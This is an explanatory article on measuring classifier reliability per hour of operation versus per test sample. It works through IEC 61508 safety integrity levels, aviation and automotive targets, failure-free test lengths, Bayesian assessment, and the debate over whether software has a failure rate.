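# Estimating a classifier's failure rate per hour of operation instead of per test sample, and when this needs fewer trials

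## Errors per sample and failures per hour

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as images with a pedestrian and images without one. Machine-learning researchers usually state its reliability as the share of inputs it gets right. Safety engineers, and the regulators who approve aircraft and chemical plants, mostly set limits in failures per hour of operation. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how often the classifier makes a decision. A classifier that is 99.99% accurate and decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour and gets an average of 3.6 wrong. If it makes one decision a year, it averages one error in 10,000 years.

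The unit matters for testing as well as for setting limits. Showing that a system fails extremely rarely takes a very large amount of failure-free testing. Whether counting hours instead of inputs would reduce that amount depends on exactly what each unit measures.

### Inputs, hours and demands

Developers measure accuracy on a test set, which contains inputs with known correct answers that they did not use in training. Accuracy is the share of those inputs the classifier gets right. The per-sample error rate, p, is 1 minus the accuracy, or 0.0001 for the classifier above.

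Strictly, p refers to the inputs the classifier will receive in use, which may differ from those collected for testing. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over every image that anyone could pass to it for the task, and they allow extra weight for images that occur more often or whose misreading would do more harm. Reliability engineers call the frequencies with which different inputs occur in use the operational profile. Nobody can run a classifier on every possible image, so test-set accuracy is only an estimate of true accuracy, and its quality depends on how the developers chose their images.

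The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operating time. Operating time is time in use, such as time on the road for a car's camera, not compute time. A million images from a camera that takes ten pictures a second represent about 28 hours of driving, even if a processor can classify them in minutes.

Software does not wear out, and a deterministic program gives the same answer to the same image every time. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on the statistics of software reliability, therefore places the chance in the inputs. Each run is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls stand for inputs that the program handles wrongly. The failure rate can be expressed per hour only because inputs arrive at a certain rate in use, called the decision rate, K.

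A dangerous failure is an error that can lead to harm. Many errors are harmless, but they all lower accuracy equally. If a car's classifier mistakes a van for a truck, it loses as much accuracy as if it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. A detector with a yes-or-no answer can make false negatives, where it misses something that is there, and false positives, where it reports something that is not. In a protective system the false negative is usually the dangerous error, but false positives can be dangerous too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then have to control the trains by hand until they have a full overview, and a wrong decision in that period could put two trains on the same section of track. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis*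 (2024) covers systems that warn pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind. It lists both false alerts and the loss of the ability to predict windshear among their potential failures.

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act correctly to prevent harm. A smoke detector that checks the air every second makes over 31 million decisions a year but may go decades without a fire. Its misses are naturally measured per fire, but its false alarms happen when nothing is burning, so the two can need different units. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore measure unintended activations, such as false alarms, per unit of time, both for systems that rarely have to act and for systems that act constantly.

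### On demand or continuously: IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that people rely on for safety, distinguishes between occasional and constant use. A function works in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, in high-demand mode if they come more often, and in continuous mode if keeping the equipment safe is part of normal running. The emergency shutdown of a chemical plant is a typical low-demand function. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation*, a page of extracts from the IEC's own explanations, gives the control of furnace burners and the fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's flight surfaces as examples of functions that run all the time.

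The unit depends on the mode of operation. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, engineers assess a low-demand function by its average probability of dangerous failure on demand, and high-demand and continuous functions by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why. A shutdown valve that has silently jammed causes no harm until the plant needs it, so engineers need to know how likely it is to be in a failed state at that moment. The failure of a burner controller may lead straight to an accident, so they need to know how often it fails.

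The IEC grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the highest risks. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight control as an example of SIL 4. A reference poster from the instrument maker PR electronics gives the failure-rate band for each level in both units. The last column below converts the highest permitted hourly failure rate into years of non-stop running.

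| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low-demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand and continuous modes) | Worst permitted hourly rate, as one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

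In every row the hourly limit is one ten-thousandth of the limit per demand. The chip maker Analog Devices says the two measures give the same result when demands come once in 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year. At the SIL 2 limits, for instance, a function that fails on one demand in a hundred and faces one demand a year fails to prevent an accident about once a century, and so does a function that fails 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

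Away from that point, the two columns no longer agree. If the SIL 2 function faces a hundred demands a year and fails once per hundred demands, it fails about once a year on average, so a limit per demand is less reassuring when demands are frequent. The once-per-year border between low and high demand is partly a convention. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students "why once per year?" as a discussion question, and they add that the low-demand measure also works for part of the high-demand range. Under a second condition, in the IEC dictionary of technical terms, a function counts as low-demand only if demands come no more than twice as often as its proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal hidden faults.

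Hardware engineers use proof tests to convert a failure rate per hour into a probability of failure per demand. Suppose a device develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a technician checks it once a year. A fault that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the device is not working when a demand comes is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. This conversion doesn't work for a classifier's mistakes, because a misread image is not a lasting fault that a technician could find and repair, and inspection doesn't change the classifier's error probability p.

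Suppose, pessimistically, that every error of the 99.99% classifier is dangerous. Consulted once a year, it lands at the very best edge of SIL 3, a hair short of SIL 4. At ten decisions a second its 3.6 errors an hour exceed even the SIL 1 limit by a factor of 360,000. (Meeting the number would not by itself earn the classifier a SIL. As the National Academies point out, a higher level also typically brings more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design constraints.)

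### Targets for aircraft and cars

In aviation, official safety targets are set per flight hour and are stricter for more severe outcomes. The FAA's guidance for large airliners applies them to failure conditions, which are aircraft states caused by one or more failures. The average probability per flight hour should be on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for a major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins; 10⁻⁷ or less for a hazardous condition, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people; and 10⁻⁹ or less for a catastrophic condition, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

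The last figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Checking such a total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft built under it and the qualitative rules have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

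The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft. Goldman and Tsotsos describe it as a limit for each key component, which is a common reading but misleading for anyone who wants to put a classifier in a cockpit. The FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, so a catastrophic condition normally requires several failures at once. A classifier with an independent backup could therefore be acceptable with a failure rate far above 10⁻⁹, but one that could destroy the aircraft by failing alone would presumably be unacceptable however low its failure rate.

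For road vehicles, Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour, citing earlier work, but the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, do not impose that figure. The manufacturer instead defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any existing accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated valet parking without changing that requirement. For valet parking, the approval authority sets pass and fail criteria for a list of scenarios, such as stopping for a small obstacle at the foot of a ramp, which is closer to counting demands than to counting hours.

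Image classifiers look very poor next to any of these numbers. Goldman and Tsotsos put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, at about 99% in 2024. This is top-5 accuracy, a generous measure that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. The National Academies call a 5% error rate on ImageNet excellent, but contrast it with critical subsystems whose failure rates are below 10⁻⁹. They conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot bridge the gap.

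The comparison mixes units, though, because the 5% is per image and 10⁻⁹ is the bottom of the SIL 4 band per hour. The size of the gap depends on the decision rate. If every error is dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows about three errors in 10¹⁴ images at ten images a second, and a classifier with a 1% error rate exceeds it by a factor of 360 billion. At one image a year, the same limit allows nearly nine errors in a million images, and the classifier exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand. These factors don't predict how a real system would do, since many ImageNet errors, such as confusions between dog breeds, would not be dangerous. Still, the National Academies' pessimism is well founded for a camera that runs all the time, but much less so for a function used once a year.

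Goldman and Tsotsos make the same mistake. They state their road limit per driving hour, but a paragraph later they test a hypothetical classifier against a car's limit of one failure in 10⁹ images. Their broader point still holds that a performance figure means little unless it is compared with a safety target, and that the estimate behind it must be very precise. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours without a failure.

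### When the hour is the wrong unit

Hours are a good measure of exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, when the danger is spread evenly over time. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a mailing-list exchange about how to compare automated cars with automated aircraft, Ladkin (2019) argued that exposure is usually better measured in time but that aviation is a special case. The most critical phases of a flight occur just once, with almost identical exposure each time. An aircraft lands once whether it has been in the air for one hour or twelve, so the number of trips is a good stand-in for exposure.

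A worked example on the website MathPages shows how dividing a per-flight risk by flight length can mislead. Two systems on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights each have a 10⁻⁸ chance per flight of failing catastrophically. That is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. The first system's risk grows with the length of the flight, while the second's is the same however long the flight is. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the first system's rate is still 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second still has a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing per flight, so its rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit, even though the system itself has not changed.

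Under an FAA rule, if a failure condition can arise only in a particular phase of flight, the applicant calculates its probability per flight and divides by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length. Nine hours of cruise on a long-haul flight therefore don't lower the calculated rate of a landing failure. A vision system that finds the runway on approach would fall under this rule, so its target would in effect be per landing. Airline safety statistics also give risk per flight. The National Academies quote a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million sectors, where a sector is a single flight from take-off to landing.

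The FAA's table of accepted probabilities for external events gives them per flight, per flight hour, or both, depending on the event. The probability of a rejected take-off is given per flight, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, because each flight has one take-off. The most severe gust that designers must allow for has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A cargo compartment fire has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

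The cargo fire also shows that a classifier can have a low failure rate per hour even if its error rate per sample is much higher. Suppose a smoke detector misses one fire in a hundred, which is the error rate of a good ImageNet model. Fires are so rare that an undetected one would occur about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per flight hour. That rate is within the limit for catastrophic failures, even if every undetected fire destroyed the aircraft. The FAA would ask for more than this calculation, because any single failure that disables fire protection with no backup should still meet the criteria for a major condition. False alarms also still add up over hours of operation. If the detector checks the air once a second and wrongly reports smoke in one check out of a million, the crew gets a false fire warning about every 280 hours.

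## How many failure-free trials or hours a claim needs

The makers of a smoke detector can learn how often it misses a fire by lighting fires on purpose instead of waiting for real ones. If the detector goes off every time, the number of fires sets an upper limit on its likely miss rate. This is a failure-free test, in which the testers fix a number of trials or hours beforehand and the system passes only if it completes them without a failure.

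### Deriving the length of the test

Take a limit on the per-sample error rate, p, and imagine a classifier exactly at that limit. It gets one input right with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that this borderline classifier would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

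The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the test needs about 3/p trials. If a smoke detector may miss at most one fire in a hundred, the exact formula gives 299 fires and the approximation gives 300. A detector worse than this limit is less likely to pass than one exactly at it.

The same reasoning works for time. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is exp(−λT). Setting exp(−λT) ≤ 0.05 gives T ≥ 3/λ. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the 3 becomes 4.6 in both formulas because ln(0.01) is about −4.6. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more testing, far less than the tenfold increase needed for a limit ten times stricter.

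Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, connects the per-input and per-hour derivations. If a program takes K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is very nearly 1 − exp(−Kpt), so the failure rate λ is K × p, and 3/λ hours of operation contain 3/p inputs. If every input is an independent trial, measuring failures per hour instead of per input therefore doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

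### The table in IEC 61508

Part 7 of IEC 61508 tabulates these figures in its Annex D, for engineers who want to rely on software that already has a history of use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper hostile to the whole practice, reproduce the table:

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% |
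|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

(Daniels and Tudor print 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99%. That is less than the figure for 95%, so it must be a slip.)

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, but most users need less testing than the table lists. SIL 4 covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, and 300,000 failure-free demands show that the probability is below 10⁻⁵, the strict end of the band. An engineer who only has to show that a function is within the limit for its level needs a tenth as much testing. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 30,000 demands for a limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand and 300 million hours for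 a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini object to the bands themselves in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), because nobody needs confidence that a failure probability is *above* some value.

Ladkin and Littlewood mainly worry that clients will look up a number without checking the conditions behind it. The arithmetic holds only if the chance of failure stays constant, nothing carries over from one trial to the next, and the testers notice every failure. The inputs in future use must also have the same distribution as those in the record. For example, suppose an odd combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred at the old site but occurs now and then at the new one, the program will fail regularly despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did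 not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

They also describe a client with 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires at 95% confidence. They argue that the only sensible trial there is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and that future runs cannot match the recorded ones because no two runs receive exactly the same inputs. Requiring an exact match seems too strict, because a sample of inputs can be informative about inputs it does not contain, as long as the same process generates both. If an exact match were necessary, nobody could test a camera system, since no two drives produce the same images. They are right about the unit, though, since 10⁸ hours may contain far fewer than 10⁸ independent trials.

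### Tests that allow failures

Testers can also plan a test that allows a few failures. The number of failures in T hours follows the Poisson distribution with mean m = λT, so the chance of seeing at most one is exp(−m) × (1 + m). That falls to 5% when m is 4.7. The chance of at most two is exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% when m is 6.3. The last two columns below give the chance that a system with a failure rate below the limit passes the 95% test.

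| Failures allowed | Length at 95% confidence | Length at 99% | Passes if true rate is 1/3 of the limit | Passes if true rate is 1/10 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/λ | 4.6/λ | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/λ | 6.6/λ | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/λ | 8.4/λ | 65% | 97% |

The failure-free test is the shortest, but it is also the most likely to reject a good system. A system whose failure rate is a third of the limit has, on average, one failure during the test, and passes with probability exp(−1), or 37%. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A manufacturer that expects to be only somewhat below the limit may well prefer to pay for a longer test.

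The testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before they start. Suppose they plan a failure-free test, see one failure, and carry on to 4.7/λ hours hoping to see no more. A borderline system can now pass either the original test or the extended one, so its chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%. Daniels and Tudor write that the experiment has to start again after any failure. That is true if the developers repair the program, because the earlier results came from a different version. If they don't change the program, a test whose plan allowed for failures can continue.

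When the goal is to measure a failure rate rather than check it against a limit, the precision depends on the number of failures observed. A count of k random failures typically varies by about √k, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k. A hundred failures give the rate to within roughly 10%, however long they took to collect. A test set of a million images measures a 1% error rate very well, because it yields about 10,000 errors. For a classifier that errs once in a million images, the same test set yields about one error, and the uncertainty is as large as the estimate.

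### Testing at aircraft levels

Butler and Finelli worked out how long a life test would take for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. That is a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for catastrophic failure conditions. In their test, engineers run n copies at once, replace any copy that fails, and stop after r failures. The expected duration is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. For r = 1, it comes to:

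| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even this is optimistic, because a test that ends at the first failure is poor at telling a good system from a bad one. Suppose the engineers want to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, and accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they have a better-than-even chance of accepting the bad one. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but raises the expected test time with 10,000 copies to 342 years.

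Butler and Finelli added that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies. They were considering fault-tolerant computers, including the hardware. Copies of a classifier are much cheaper, so testing is more likely to be limited by the supply of realistic inputs with known correct answers. Butler and Finelli also found that the required test time is much shorter for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly.

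Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement has diminishing returns as a way to shorten the test. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less risk. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied a model of this improvement to failures of a command and control system. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six programs to their mission target, assuming ten inputs a second. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be repaired would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

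### Tuning a classifier to pass

Developers can often make a classifier pass a test by moving its threshold, which they can't do with a jet engine. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses this adjustment, with the example of software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. The serious error is letting a minor buy alcohol, since flagging an adult only means that a shop assistant has to look. The testers collect photographs of 12- to 17-year-olds, set the threshold just above the highest age the software estimates for any of them, and report how many adults still get through unchecked. The paper uses the formula above to choose 60, 600 and 1,500 photographs for error limits of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% at 95% confidence.

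Every classifier passes such a test because its threshold is set to make it pass, but a stricter threshold causes more false alarms. On a public set of face photographs, one version of the OR-CNN algorithm let 51% of adults through when the threshold was set using 60 photographs of minors, but only 5% when it was set using 1,550. For a version of CORAL-CNN, a competing algorithm, the share fell from 40% to 34%. The test with 60 photographs would therefore have favoured OR-CNN, which did far worse than CORAL-CNN with 1,550.

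Ivrissimtzis and colleagues ran no experiment on developers' own tuning, but they note that one may assume developers of other products have already adjusted them to pass. They also warn that a system can look more reliable when its threshold is set after the test instead of beforehand. Adjusting only the threshold does limited damage. More than a share p of future minors can get past the threshold only if all n photographs came from the other 1 − p, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression as before. So if the photographs are a random sample of the minors who will use the till, 60 of them still support a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

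Repeated attempts do much more harm. A borderline classifier passes an ordinary failure-free test 5% of the time, so a developer who submits it 14 times, with fresh photographs each time, has a better-than-even chance of passing at least once. Retraining on the photographs that caused a failure and then testing on them again invalidates the guarantee. Choosing the model with the fewest false alarms from several that share a test set causes a subtler form of the same problem, because it favours models whose threshold came out too low by luck.

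Labeling errors matter too. In one set of 215 children and teenagers, people guessed an average age of nearly 43 for a boy recorded as six. This was evidently a clerical error, but a rule that allowed no failures would have required cashiers to check everyone who looked under 43. Excluding him lowered the threshold to 29.

### What a failure-free record predicts

A 95% confidence level means that a borderline system, whose failure rate is exactly at the claimed limit, would pass the test 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% chance that the system is good. Someone about to rely on a particular system probably wants to know the chance that it will keep working, given that it has worked so far. Bayesian statistics can give this probability, but it needs a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test. The test results are then used to update these probabilities,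 and the updated set is called the posterior.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper starts from a prior that treats all values of λ as equally likely, as a stand-in for knowing nothing. After T failure-free hours, each value of λ is weighted by exp(−λT), the chance that it would have produced such a record. Scaled so that the total is 1, the posterior is T × exp(−λT). The chance of surviving t more hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that posterior:

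∫ exp(−λt) × T exp(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running for another thousand, a one-in-ten chance of running for another nine thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. For an even chance of another billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

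Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since it treats absurdly high failure rates as being as likely as low ones. Another common prior for expressing ignorance, proportional to 1/√λ, raises the even chance to 71%. Such choices of prior change the answer by a small factor, while feasible testing falls short of aircraft requirements by several orders of magnitude.

They then asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, from only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In their two examples, the observer already gave it a 46% or a 49.9% chance. They concluded that one must believe in a million-hour system at the start to believe in one at the end. This is a little too strong, because their formula also allows an observer who initially gives the system a 25% chance of lasting a million hours and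 an even chance of failing within the first thousand. This observer thinks the system is probably either poor or extremely reliable. Surviving the test makes a poor system much less likely, which doubles the 25% to 50%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

That observer's reasoning is useful only if there is some basis for believing the system may be superb. Few experts can state a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference takes one or two probabilities they can defend and assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

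Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out an early version of this worst-case argument in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure per demand is below y. In the worst case, that probability is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. The researchers had met engineers who reasoned that 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ made it safe to treat 10⁻³ as certain. The formula gives about 10⁻², ten times higher than 10⁻³, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

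Failure-free testing helps a great deal here, since a system that always fails cannot survive even one trial. Suppose the expert gives some probability θ that the system has no faults at all, and says nothing more. The worst place for the remaining probability is just above the limit p, where the system breaks the claim but is hardest to catch. After n failure-free trials, the doubt that remains is

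(1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

which falls to 5% when n is about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ p. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general formula for a different quantity, the worst-case chance that a system will handle a given number of further demands. The last column below applies it to a system that has already handled the same number without a failure.

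| Prior chance that the system is fault-free | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in a limit p | Worst-case chance of handling as many demands again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/p | 48% |
| 50% | 2.9/p | 83% |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 97% |
| 95% | none | 99% |

If an assessor starts with a 50% belief that the system is perfect, the failure-free test needed is only slightly shorter than the ordinary 3/p trials. A weaker belief makes it longer than 3/p, and only a belief close to certainty shortens it greatly. Prior belief helps more in predicting whether the system will complete a long run of future demands without failure, where a 50% belief in perfection raises the predicted chance from 50% to at least 83%.

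The claim therefore depends heavily on the prior, which needs evidence of its own. Salako and Muhammad list long successful use elsewhere, code that others have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of evidence from the development process. If a development method has succeeded on all n products so far, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten products. But that figure depends on knowing that all ten succeeded, and showing that each was ultra-reliable would itself have taken an enormous amount of failure-free use.

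It is rarely credible to start from the belief that a trained classifier is perfect, because one error on a test set disproves it. Salako and Muhammad's more recent work starts from the weaker belief that the classifier meets an engineering target stricter than the claim. If the target is ten times stricter, the test lengths in the table grow by only about a ninth, so the method still works in principle. But someone has to justify the belief in the target, and doing that by testing alone takes 300,000 error-free inputs for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵.

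Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each decision by the monitor is one trial, however many camera images went into it. Their example log has 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two misses. They found that when failures are logged without their type, even a cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Building the log is also hard, because when the monitor brakes and the outcome is safe, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related approach to language models, using a range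 of probabilities instead of a single prior.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), further successes can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence if the assessor has weak prior evidence and cannot rule out strong correlation between tests.

### Whether software has a failure rate at all

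Some engineers think that none of this applies to software. Daniels and Tudor argue that if a program's reliability must be given a number, it can only be 1 or 0. Standards also differ. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns against using software levels as failure rates, and gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, on the grounds that the results could not be trusted.

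The usual model of software failure is the urn model, in which the randomness comes from the inputs. In a 2015 mailing-list thread, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor accepted that the environment is probably random but denied that the software has a reliability. The reply suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". For a classifier, this looks like a dispute about words, since an error rate is meaningless without an operational profile.

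Daniels and Tudor give more serious examples. One program adds 1 to a counter every time it runs, and after 65,535 perfect runs it is certain to fail on the next, when the counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, although the statistical calculation is the same for both.

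Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these are errors in applying the method. A trial needs a known starting state, and a program with a growing counter starts each run in a different one. A record from before 29 February contains no information about how the program handles an input it has never received. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue in their letter that if behaviour depends on the date, the test must sample all the dates on which the system will run, and that leaving some out is a textbook mistake.

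Both replies are right about the method, but they require testers to know that the date matters, which can be hard. Ladkin acknowledges this and recounts an experiment in which jamming GPS signals at sea disabled a ship's radar, although its manufacturer said that it did not use GPS. One small component took its timing from GPS. On the million copies, he sees no relevant difference between the two experiments. That holds if nothing builds up inside the program while it runs, but not for faults that appear only after a long time, such as a slowly filling memory.

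How much of this carries over to a classifier depends on its design. An image classifier that treats each picture separately has no counter to overflow and is close to the memoryless program that the statistics require, but a system that tracks objects from frame to frame has memory. The objection about unseen inputs applies to both. A new kind of road sign or a different camera could cause failures that testing missed, as 29 February could in Daniels and Tudor's program.

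Littlewood and Strigini's strongest counterexample is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose software-based protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Demands on the system are rare, so one is unlikely to affect the next. According to Bishop and colleagues, the original requirement was a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A simpler hardware system provided backup, and a review showed that 10⁻³ would be enough. Extensive statistical testing supported that figure with high confidence, but only after the regulators had licensed the reactor, so it only confirmed their decision. Showing 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes only about 4,600 failure-free demands.

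Neither side thinks testing before entry into service can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on disciplined development and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the DO-178B standard failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument. It would have to show that the software achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. The record also leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

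Ladkin's practical objection to giving up statistics is that engineers would have to discard good evidence. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The software predates IEC 61508, and a strict reading of the standard would require the company to replace it with a new version that has no operating record.

Proof, the alternative that Daniels and Tudor prefer, is mostly unavailable for image classifiers. It needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers train classifiers on examples largely because no such specification exists.

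## When counting by time needs fewer trials

Developers who can't prove that a classifier is correct have to test it, and the number of trials they need depends heavily on how often it makes a decision. Showing that a system has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour takes about a trillion trials if it decides ten times a second, but only about 3,400 if it decides once a year.

### From errors per input to failures per hour

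Butler and Finelli derive a failure rate λ of about Kp per hour for a program that takes K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. Even when p is 1%, this approximation is off by only half a percent.

The 3/p rule for 95% confidence therefore becomes 3K/λ trials, and the test time is that number multiplied by the time per trial. The table below gives the results for a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, assuming that every error is dangerous and each trial takes a tenth of a second.

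| Decision rate | Permitted errors per decision | Failure-free trials | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3,400 years |
| One an hour | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 35 days |
| One a day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 million | 35 hours |
| One a year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,400 | 6 minutes |

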